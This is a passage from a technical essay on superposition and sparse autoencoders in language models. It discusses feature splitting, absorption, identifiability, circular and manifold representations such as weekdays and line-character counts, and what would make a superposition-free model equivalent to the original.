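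They also found latents in larger SAEs that resembled several latents in a smaller one, as if the larger SAE had combined features instead of dividing them. To test this, they trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary, treating each direction as a data point. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per direction, and explained 55% of the variance. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents were also similar to the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

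This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are not atomic, but it doesn't show what the model does with them. The meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained, and the unexplained part might include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Shi and colleagues point out that the method analyzes the SAE's directions without testing activations or interventions. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique, complete and atomic set of units exists, and advise choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

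Their example of colored shapes shows why this matters for the target. Suppose a layer has six neurons, one for each of three colors and three shapes, and every input shows a single colored shape at full strength. An SAE might learn these six features, or nine latents for the combinations, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty encourages the nine latents, because only one is then active per input instead of two.

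Both lists describe the same layer. On the list of six, the features' directions are perpendicular, so the layer has no superposition. On the list of nine, the direction for "blue square" is the sum of those for "blue" and "square", so it has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the direction for "blue circle". A ReLU decoder can still read every combination exactly by adding the activations of the two relevant neurons and subtracting 1. The nine features are therefore in superposition under the definition that requires both overlap and recoverability, with a packing degree of 1.5.

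An SAE can split features even when the data have no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on 100-dimensional data from two round clusters, where the true number of features is two by construction. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two. This held for every penalty weight up to about 7, so a moderately higher penalty would not have prevented the splitting. Presumably the extra latents captured some of the random spread within the clusters. Makelov and colleagues also found that GPT-2 small's SAE latents split a two-valued property, the position of a name in a sentence, among at least ten latents. Most of these were active on separate small groups of prompts with no obvious theme.

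### Absorption

Splitting still leaves the property covered. In feature absorption, however, a general latent stays in the dictionary but does not activate on some of the inputs it should respond to, because a more specific latent activates instead. Shi and colleagues describe a small example from Chanin and colleagues (2025) in which absorption makes the description sparser without making it less accurate.

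Let feature 1 be "the word begins with S" and feature 2 be "the word is *short*". Feature 2 can occur only together with feature 1. Their directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular and have length one, and both features are either off or on at strength 1. The activation vector $h$ then has three possible values: $0$, $w_1$ for an S-word other than "short", and $w_1 + w_2$ for "short". Let the second have probability $p_{10} = 0.08$ and the third $p_{11} = 0.02$. Consider SAEs with two latents of the form

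$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w_1 - \delta w_2)\cdot h\big), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot h), \qquad d_1 = w_1, \qquad d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1,$$

where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 0$, the latents are the two features. For other values, the reconstruction of "short" is

$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2,$$

which is still exact, as are the other two. But the average of the L1 penalty is

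$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta),$$

which falls from 0.12 at $\delta = 0$ to 0.10 at $\delta = 1$. At that point the first latent has become "begins with S, unless the word is *short*", and the second carries the information about the letter as well as the word. The standard penalty, which multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, falls less because $d_2$ gets longer, but it still falls, from 0.12 to about 0.108.

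The calculation covers only this family of SAEs, so it doesn't prove that the best possible SAE absorbs. It does show that absorption doesn't require superposition, because the two features never overlapped and there were two dimensions to hold them.

For this reason, a model without superposition would still have this ambiguity. It could have one neuron for all S-words and one for "short", or one neuron for S-words other than "short" and one for "short". Both versions have two features on two neurons with no overlap, and each can pass every test in the previous section on its own list of features. A builder who penalized neuron activations during training would push the model toward the second version, because its average activation is lower.

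According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin and colleagues found some evidence of absorption when they studied first letters in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. One latent detected words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short", where a latent specific to that word activated instead. Removing the specific latent reduced the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the average incorrect one, by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the latent's direction that pointed along a separately trained detector for the letter, so the latent seems to have carried the missing information.

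This intervention concerns one latent in one dictionary. In a wider survey of SAEs, the average absorption rate reached about 35% and increased with both dictionary size and sparsity. But the rate depends on three thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and the researchers did not estimate how often the measure gives false positives. The measure also covers only spelling, which may be unusually prone to absorption because its hierarchy is so strict.

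### Hedging

Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, but small dictionaries have a different problem, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. An SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges features that tend to occur together. In the example of "short", suppose the SAE has only one latent, and we ignore the penalty. If the latent's direction is exactly $w_1$, it reconstructs the other S-words perfectly but misses feature 2 on "short", for an average squared error of 0.020. Tilting the direction about 13 degrees toward $w_2$ reduces the error to 0.015, but the latent then no longer represents only the letter S.

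The number of latents allowed to be active also matters. Shi and colleagues describe later work by Chanin and a coauthor, which found that too few active latents produced mixtures of correlated features and too many produced mixtures of another kind. The list of features therefore depends on at least two settings that the researcher has to choose.

A merged latent may not be a mistake, because the model itself may have merged the features. If a model always treats two correlated properties alike, a latent for their combination describes the model correctly, even if a person would list the properties separately.

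### Is the tool at fault?

A natural reply is that splitting, absorption and hedging are faults of SAEs, and that the model has a definite list of features which a better tool would find. This is clearly right in the toy examples, where the true features existed and the SAE got them wrong. The Gemma result also gives this view some support, because the model appears to use a general direction for the letter S even on a word where the SAE's general latent does not activate.

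There is also evidence that the training objective affects which features an SAE finds. *End-to-end* SAEs learn to preserve the model's output instead of just its activations. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found that their directions were closer to perpendicular than those of ordinary SAEs at almost every layer it compared, and interprets this as a sign of less splitting. But Shi and colleagues report that purely end-to-end SAEs learned different features when trained with different random seeds, while ordinary ones did not. These results make it hard to argue that either kind finds the model's own list of features.

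Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the seed in much more detail in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seed, each with 16,384 latents and the 64 strongest active on each token. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it leveled off at around 8%. An older kind of SAE with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, which fits the high agreement Leask and colleagues found. However, it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

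The unstable latents matter less than you would expect from their number. They are active less often than stable ones, and removing them did much less damage, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but together they spanned roughly the same subspace. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had far fewer stable latents, so stability seems to reflect something the model learned.

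Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, while latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

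If they are right, the information in the activations is more stable than the list of latents. That helps for some purposes, such as checking whether a region of activation space matters to the output. It helps less with defining the superposition-free model, because a plane can hold 2 features or 20, and that number determines how many neurons a model with one neuron per feature should have.

The stability figures also depend on a fairly generous standard. Like Leask and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues count two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. In the absorption example, the absorbing latent is 45 degrees from the true feature, so the two would count as a match. Two unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions would almost never be this close, so the matches are not due to chance, but matched latents may still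 mean different things.

### Rules for choosing one list

Another approach is to accept that many lists fit and adopt a rule for choosing among them. Matryoshka SAEs build such a rule into training. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own, a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on. In the example, if the latent for S-words has to reconstruct the activations alone, being inactive on "short" raises the squared error on that word from 1 to 2, so training favors keeping it active. But a latent that has to reconstruct alone is like one in a tiny dictionary, and we have seen that such a latent does best by tilting toward features it should leave out.

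Nesting can also make SAEs more consistent. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, a related design reduced the share of unstable latents from 9.8% to 2.8%, with a small loss of accuracy. But Shi and colleagues object that nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance and doesn't show that the model uses it. Runs with the same built-in preference would produce similar latents even if that preference were wrong.

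A more principled rule is to choose the dictionary that describes the data in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to write down the dictionary itself. A larger dictionary is then better only if it shortens the rest of the description by more bits than it adds. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) applied this rule, called minimum description length, to choosing the size of a dictionary long before anyone used SAEs on language models.

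*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies the rule to feature splitting. Suppose two features A and B are each on or off. An SAE can have a latent for each, or it can have three latents that are never active together: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both. Splitting always reduces the average number of active latents, so a sparsity penalty always favors it. The number of bits needed to record which latents are active behaves differently. If a latent is active with probability $p$, recording it takes

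$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input on average. If A and B each occur 10% of the time and are independent, two latents take 0.94 bits and three take 0.95, so the rule says not to split. If they occur together half of the times that either one occurs, at a rate of 5% of inputs, three latents take only 0.86 bits and the rule says to split.

This rule improves on the sparsity penalty because it gives a reason to stop, but it fails to penalize absorption. With the probabilities used above, the latents for "begins with S" and "short" are active on 10% and 2% of inputs and take 0.61 bits if coded separately. After absorption they are active on 8% and 2%, and take 0.54. A code that uses the fact that "short" always begins with S takes 0.54 bits for both lists, because each list records which of the three possible inputs occurred. So on this example the rule either favors absorption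 or scores the two lists equally.

*Interpretability as Compression* and similar approaches choose a list. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to get a stable count without one. They calculate each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs, and define the effective number of features as

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

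$F$ is 100 if 100 latents have equal shares, and much lower if a few of them dominate. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. A larger dictionary need not increase $F$ if the extra latents are rarely active.

In toy models, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' weights. Bereska and colleagues also trained a network with 64 neurons on a task with a known, limited number of meaningful features, and tried dictionaries from half to 16 times the size of the layer. As the dictionary grew, the effective count leveled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if it was weak. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 active latents came to about 5,600 effective features.

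The paper describes $F$ as the minimum number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference, but that can't be right if every feature on the list needs its own neuron. In the absorption example, $F$ is 1.57 for the true features and 1.65 for the absorbed ones, but a superposition-free layer needs two neurons in both cases. A very rare feature adds almost nothing to $F$ but needs a whole neuron, as a common one does. The paper recommends using the measure to compare networks under identical settings rather than as an absolute count. It seems useful for that purpose, and could show that one model has less superposition than another, but not that a model has none.

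### When the data determine the list

Mathematicians have studied for decades when a set of sparse sums determines the directions that make them up. The classical condition uses the *spark* of a dictionary, which is the size of the smallest group of its directions in which one is a weighted sum of the others. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if the spark is greater than $2k$, no activation vector has two different descriptions with $k$ or fewer active features. The pentagon from the first section has a spark of 3, so this guarantee covers one active feature at a time but not two. This fits the earlier finding that two active features can produce the same activation vector as a third.

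This condition covers reading strengths when the directions are already known. Finding the directions from data requires stronger assumptions, and nobody knows whether language models satisfy them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether even the dictionaries SAEs learn meet the usual conditions. It adds that an ordinary SAE computes its latents in a single, nearly linear step, which is too simple to find the solutions the theorems are about.

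*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that, given sparse enough features and enough data, the smallest set of features that accounts for the activations can be identified without knowing the number of features in advance. Choosing the smallest set would settle the colored-shapes example in favor of six features, but it would not help with absorption, where both lists have two features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a proof by Cui and colleagues that SAEs recover extremely sparse features whose directions have no positive dot products with one another. A space of $m$ dimensions can contain at most $2m$ such directions, so the proof covers at most two features per dimension, far fewer than the number of latents in most of the dictionaries for GPT-2 small.

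Peng and colleagues make the best case for a single correct list. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from a list of $M$, and that the features' directions are spread out enough for their strengths to be recoverable. They prove that if every combination of $K$ features occurs at sufficiently varied strengths, no other list describes the activations exactly with fewer active features, and any shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many. They also prove that an SAE too small to hold all the features will still find the most common ones, as long as the remaining features are rare enough in total.

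This leads to the prediction that most features found by a small SAE should also appear in every larger one, contrary to the usual account of splitting. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. Of the 4,096 latents in one SAE, about 70% had a match in each of the five larger ones. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal components, a standard way of finding directions without any sparsity, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%.

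Peng and colleagues also predicted that general features lost to splitting would come back in even larger dictionaries. A latent for words beginning with "a" did roughly this, getting worse as the dictionary grew and then improving again. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, which suggests the limit on active latents caused it. This may explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose SAEs had about 43 active latents at every size from 3,072 up, while Peng and colleagues raised the limit from 32 to 128. Repeating the meta-SAE experiment with more active latents would test this explanation.

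I find this fairly convincing evidence that common features are not just artifacts of dictionary size, but much weaker evidence for a complete list. The roughly 3,000 latents that persisted from the 4,096-latent SAE make up only about 2% of the largest dictionary, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the rest are real. Peng and colleagues expect $M$, the number that would fix the width of a superposition-free layer, to be very large, but they don't know its value. Their experiments also used the outputs of embedding models rather than the internal layers of a model that generates text.

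Hierarchies are a deeper problem. When one feature (the child) implies another (the parent), the child never occurs without the parent, which violates the condition that every combination occurs. Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough SAE can still recover which inputs activate each feature, but they acknowledge that the directions are no longer unique. Suppose the parent's direction is (1, 0) and the child's is (0.5, 0.87), an angle of 60 degrees. We can subtract half of the parent's direction from the child's, leaving (0, 0.87), and compensate by adding half of the child's strength to the parent's. The activations don't change, and each feature is still active on the same inputs, but the two directions are now perpendicular. Whether a parent and child overlap is therefore partly a matter of convention, even when everyone agrees on the list of features.

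Sometimes it is unclear which list of features is correct. If features are either on or off, as in the absorption example, the uniqueness theorem applies to the absorbed list, which never needs more than one active latent. "Short" and "begins with S, unless the word is *short*" would then be the true features. Peng and colleagues rule this out for hierarchies by assuming that a child's strength can exceed its parent's, since absorption would then require a negative strength for the parent. This assumption about the data is reasonable, but it may hold for some pairs of features and not for others.

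A builder could claim less, for example by listing only features that are common and persist across dictionary sizes and seeds. That claim would be testable, but it would leave out the rare features that are most likely to be in superposition. It would also still assume that each feature has a single direction. A feature that curves through several dimensions can split into more and more latents as the dictionary grows, even when there are no more features to find.

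## Counting features that are not single directions

Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, and every input names exactly one day. If each day is a feature with its own direction, neighboring directions have a dot product of 0.62 and all other pairs have negative dot products. A decoder can take the dot product of the activations with each direction, subtract 0.62, apply a ReLU and divide by 0.38. The result is 1 for the named day and 0 for the other six. The decoder recovers seven overlapping features without error from two dimensions, so the packing degree is 3.5.

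But we could also say that the layer has one feature, the day of the week, whose value is a point in a plane. This feature has nothing to overlap with, and two perpendicular coordinates give its value exactly, so the layer has no superposition. The activations are the same under both descriptions, but only the first implies superposition. A superposition-free model would therefore need seven perpendicular directions in place of the circle under the first description, but can keep the circle under the second.

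Allowing only linear decoders doesn't resolve this. The best linear decoder explains only a third of the variance of each day, so the seven features would pass just because a linear decoder can't read them well.

### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles like this in real models. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A location feature might split into latitude and longitude, and a dog breed feature into the separate breeds. To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions and scored each group on how hard it was to split. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the 20th century were all in the top 28, and each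 formed a circle in calendar order.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly. To intervene, they took the activations at the word for the day, kept the five directions with the most variance, and fitted a linear map from these to a circle. They replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's, and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all prompts so that the model could not recover the original day from it. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as swapping in the whole activation vector from a prompt about the other day. When they moved the point to many other positions in the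 plane, Mistral's answer changed with the point's angle.

Engels and colleagues conclude that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, though they call the evidence for their broader hypothesis preliminary. The intervention is good evidence that the models use the plane but weaker evidence that the plane holds a single feature, because the decoder that reads seven separate days would respond the same way. That decoder's strongest reading also depends only on the angle, and moving the point from Monday to Friday turns the Monday reading off and the Friday reading on.

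The arithmetic may not happen on the calendar circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 and then converting 14 to February. When they moved the internal result of a months question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the sum, or the sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Much of the adding depends on 28 neurons in one layer, and disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. These neurons work with circles on which numbers repeat every 5, 10 or 20, whatever the length of the calendar cycle. So the computation uses planes other than the one in which the months form a circle. This result is for one model, and Mistral may do it differently.

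### One feature or twelve

Circles can also arise from features that each have a single direction. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress and restore 12 artificial features, arranged in a cycle so that each tended to occur with its neighbors. With fewer than 6 dimensions, a network with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it put them in opposite pairs. With 12, each feature got its own perpendicular direction and the circle disappeared.

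The circle is useful in a narrow layer because overlap between features that occur together can support the correct reading instead of corrupting it. Prieto and colleagues also saw this in real text. A network that compressed 10,000 words into 1,000 dimensions arranged the names of the months in a circle, and January appears in more passages with February than with August. "Christmas" pointed in a similar direction to "December", so the presence of one helped the network restore the other.

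If the circle of months in language models comes from twelve features in superposition, a model without superposition would have no circle. But the circle should remain however wide the model is if Engels and colleagues are right.

We can't tell from a plot of a circle which account is correct, or even whether the features lie in a plane. In the 1,000-dimensional network, a linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98. A linear decoder can reproduce only two independent patterns of variation from a plane, which would hardly be enough for twelve words that occur in many combinations. The directions must therefore extend into dimensions that a plot of the top two leaves out.

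Training increasingly wide models on the same text and seeing whether the circle disappears could separate the accounts. Each group of features would have to be checked separately, because in the word networks the months lost their structure at a smaller width than the Roman numerals did. Prieto and colleagues suggest another test, checking whether neighbors on the circle occur together more often. Networks trained on modular addition form circles even when the training data contain no such correlations. These networks represent the sine and cosine of an angle because they compute with them. Keeping only those coordinates preserved 94% accuracy, and removing them left 3%. The test is less informative for days and months, because neighbors in the calendar also tend to occur together in text, so both accounts predict the same order.

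A third test is whether the points between two days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved the activations toward Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push along a separate early-late direction changed it by between one and two hours. In about 33,000 excerpts of web text, the days formed seven distinct clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift that all seven days shared in each context.

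This is fairly strong evidence that the weekday circle consists of seven separate states, which could be seven features or seven values of one feature. Either way, the separation matters for the definition of irreducibility. If the activations lie on seven clean spokes, a line along Monday's spoke contains a seventh of them and none of the rest, so under the strict definition the circle is a mixture of simpler features. Engels and colleagues use graded scores instead, because real activations are too noisy for the strict version. Gupta and colleagues note that days are already discrete, so a concept that varies continuously, such as color, may behave differently.

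### A quantity has no natural number of parts

The opening calculation does not depend on the number seven. If we put 365 dates on the circle, the same kind of decoder reads all of them, and the packing degree is 182.5. For a quantity that varies continuously around the circle, the count has no upper limit. In practice, noise limits the count. The gap between the correct reading and the nearest wrong one, before rescaling, is 0.38 for seven days, 0.13 for twelve months and 0.00015 for 365 dates. The count would therefore depend on how small a gap we accept.

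Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a quantity of this kind in Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the breaks, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains, although it receives tokens rather than characters. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Replacing one count's average with another's within those six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line.

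They also analyzed the curve using a dictionary of 10 million latents, which they had trained with a method related to the SAE. Ten of the latents responded to the character count, each over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters. Two or three were active at a time, and together the ten reproduced the curve closely. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports latents with similar hill-shaped responses in open models.

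The same curve, which lies in six dimensions, could count as one feature, ten latents or 150 values. The ten latents would give a packing degree of about 1.7. The 150 values would give 25 if a decoder could read each one exactly, but the researchers' best estimates were off by about 5 characters. The ten latents are not arbitrary, because they also appeared in dictionaries of other sizes, though some of them split further by line width.

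A dictionary could in principle devote a very large number of latents to one such curve. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as more latents divided the circle into smaller arcs. (A manifold here is a curve or curved surface in activation space.) They then worked out how an ideal SAE would divide $N$ latents among many features. Suppose that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that giving a feature $n$ latents reduces its loss in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that receive any latents grows only as

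$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary a thousand times as large would find only about 126 times as many features. The other latents would divide common features more finely. In one simulation, a single continuous feature took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. The best reason for doubt is that real features also vary in strength. When they let the points vary in distance from the center as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension. They also found few nearly parallel latents in SAEs for a small Google model, though they would expect more if many latents were sharing a curve. A growing dictionary is therefore weak evidence that features are continuous,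 since the extra latents could also represent rarer features or result from the training objective splitting discrete ones.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how SAEs represent curves in Llama-3.1-8B. In the ideal case, which they call capture, a few latents span the subspace that contains the curve, and the same ones are active everywhere on it. The alternative is tiling, where different latents cover different stretches of the curve. They trained five kinds of SAE and counted the latents needed to reconstruct the curves for concepts such as temperature, color and the day of the week. All five needed many more latents than the curves had dimensions. When the concept was calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, activating every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.

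Bhalla and colleagues call this mixture of overlapping and partly redundant latents "dilution". They suggest it could explain why SAEs with different random seeds learn different latents, since an SAE can tile the same curve in many equally good ways. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents span a fairly stable subspace.

### What the curve may be for

Removing superposition by giving every value its own neuron, at whatever resolution the task needs, could change what the model does. The character count would take 150 neurons instead of six dimensions, and the model would lose the curve on which it now represents the count, which seems to help with the computation.

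To tell that a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the character count $i$ with the line width $k$. It does this with attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, which transforms two vectors linearly and takes their dot product. If the model represented each number as a distance along a single direction, the result would be proportional to $i \times k$. This product grows with both numbers and doesn't reveal whether they are close. Suppose instead that the count is at angle $\omega i$ on a circle and the width at angle $\omega k$. If attention rotates the count by a further $\omega r$, the dot product is

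$$\cos\big(\omega(k - i - r)\big),$$

which has a peak when exactly $r$ characters remain, regardless of the width. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention does roughly this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the transformation, the directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count was almost parallel to a slightly larger width. Several attention units with different offsets together estimated how many characters were left.

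This rotation needs only a plane, but more dimensions can put neighboring counts farther apart. On a single circle of radius 1, neighboring counts out of 150 are only about 0.04 apart. If the six dimensions form three planes, and the point goes around them once, three times and nine times over the 150 counts, the distance increases to about 0.23 with the vector's length unchanged. A straight line could also separate the counts, but the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1.

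The drawback of the twisting is that some distant counts overlap a little. Gurnee and colleagues describe these overlaps as the geometric counterpart of interference. With 150 perpendicular directions, no counts would overlap, but neighboring counts would also lose their similarity, which is useful when the model's estimate is a few characters off. Attention would also have to match 150 separate directions instead of rotating a curve in six dimensions.

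*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) also provides some evidence from training. It describes fine-tuning a language model so that its internal values move toward a chosen shape. On a months task, training toward idealized circles reached 73.3% accuracy, and none of the alternatives did better. Training toward an evenly spaced line reached 29.0%, no improvement on the original model. The comparison is not quite fair to the line, because its readout was fitted to addition problems and did not transfer to months. These results suggest that circles can help, but they don't show that circles are necessary.

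### Comparing subspaces

The natural repair is to let each feature have a subspace of any dimension and to measure overlap between subspaces. Engels and colleagues propose that two features are nearly perpendicular if

$$|x \cdot y| \leq \delta$$

for every unit vector $x$ in the first subspace and every unit vector $y$ in the second. Bhalla and colleagues add up the dimensions of all the subspaces and say that superposition arises when the total exceeds the width. In a layer with three dimensions, a plane for days and a plane for months must share a line, so $\delta$ is 1 and the total is 4. With a fourth dimension, the planes can be perpendicular. A superposition-free model would then need two dimensions for the days and about six for the character count, and it could keep both curves.

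This repair requires someone to decide which directions belong together. Like declaring the neurons to be the features, this can make the test too easy. The pentagon passes as one two-dimensional feature, and any layer passes as one large feature. Irreducibility is meant to prevent this. In its strict form, it rules out the pentagon when only one feature is active at a time, because each arrow is a line that contains part of the activity. But for the same reason, it splits the seven spokes of the week into separate features. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and takes no account of how the model uses a feature. Several correlated features could therefore pass as one.

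The grouping also depends on the method. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, but when Bhalla and colleagues tried this on latents for colors, days and temperature, it failed to recover the three groups. Grouping latents by whether they tend to activate together or exclude each other worked better. It also revealed a curve that nobody had looked for, representing the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still regard grouping latents after training as a workaround.

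Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, build the groups into the dictionary, which they tested on image models. Their block-sparse featurizer replaces individual latents with blocks of $b$ directions each. In one version, the directions in block $g$ are perpendicular and form the columns of a matrix $D_g$, and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{h} = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g, \qquad z_g = D_g^{\top} h,$$

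where $S$ contains the $k$ blocks for which $z_g$ is longest. Only a few blocks are active on any input, but nothing pushes the numbers within a block toward zero. As *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains, a whole circle of colors can therefore switch on as one unit, with no incentive to divide it into arcs.

This removes one cause of tiling, but the researcher now has to choose the block size as well as the number of blocks. With blocks of two, the six dimensions of the character count would need at least three blocks. With blocks of six, the week would leave four directions free, and nothing in the method would stop an unrelated feature from occupying them. The researcher might be able to choose a different size for each feature, but that would again require a rule for deciding where one feature ends and another begins.

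### Features that are almost always active

The case for superposition relies on sparse features, but many SAE latents are active on a large share of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and Stolfo (2025) tested whether these dense latents are artifacts of SAE training. They removed the dense latents' subspace and trained new SAEs on what was left. Few new dense latents appeared, which suggests that the density comes from the model's activations and not from the SAE. Some of the original dense latents tracked position in the text, and others related to parts of speech or to how uncertain the model was about the next token.

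Dense features should be the least likely to share dimensions, so a superposition-free model might treat them much as an ordinary model does. But they are hard to count. Sun and Stolfo found that dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent one quantity that takes both signs. The pair has a packing degree of 2 if we count it as two features in one dimension, but involves no overlap if we count it as one signed feature. This is the same counting problem as with the weekdays, but in one dimension instead of on a circle.

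### Information in the magnitude

The length of an activation vector can carry information too. This often fits the standard picture, in which length represents a feature's strength. When Gupta and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that were ambiguous between two days, the activations mostly stayed near the spoke of one day but moved 21% to 27% closer to the center, so distance from the center seems to reflect confidence.

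*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that fits less well. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time, were trained to repeat sequences. The smallest networks stored tokens from different positions at different magnitudes. In a simplified version, each token has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and the network adds the first token at strength 1 and the second at strength 0.1. The coordinate for token B is then 0.1 or 1.1 if B comes second, and 0 or 1 if it does not. No single threshold separates these cases, so a decoder has to identify the first token and subtract it before reading the second.

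"B comes first" and "B comes second" have exactly the same direction here, so they overlap as much as two features can. Comparing subspaces doesn't help, because they share one. This is limited evidence about language models, since only the networks with 48 or 64 hidden dimensions relied entirely on this method. In this task, the networks with 128 or more learned a different way to store the sequence, with each position in its own linear subspace, rather than the same representation with more room between its parts.

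## Deciding what makes two models the same

Whether a wider network that solves a task by a different method is still "the same model" depends on what has to match. That could be the average loss, the output on each input, the features, or the computation that produces and uses the features.

| What has to match | Does a superposition-free counterpart exist? | Is it unique? | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
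| Average loss | Yes, if it can be large enough | No | Measure both losses on new text |
| Output on each input | Yes, but it has to copy the original's errors | No | Compare outputs on a sample of inputs |
| Features | Yes, for any finite list | Only the layer that holds the features | Read each listed feature in both models |
| Computation | Depends on the level of detail | Depends on the level of detail | Change matching parts of both models and compare the effects |

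### Equal loss and equal outputs

Equal loss is a weak requirement for calling two models the same. For example, a network with 50 neurons that is trained to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs can compute the ReLU of half of them and ignore the rest. If active inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the average squared error is 1/6 for an ignored input when it is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. Two networks that keep opposite halves have the same loss but no features in common.

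Requiring equal outputs on every input is much stricter, but a counterpart still exists in principle. A language model accepts a finite number of texts, so a network could have one neuron for each. For a small model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 512 tokens, that would take about $10^{2400}$ neurons. The network would be free of superposition only if its features were defined as ones like "the text is exactly this one".

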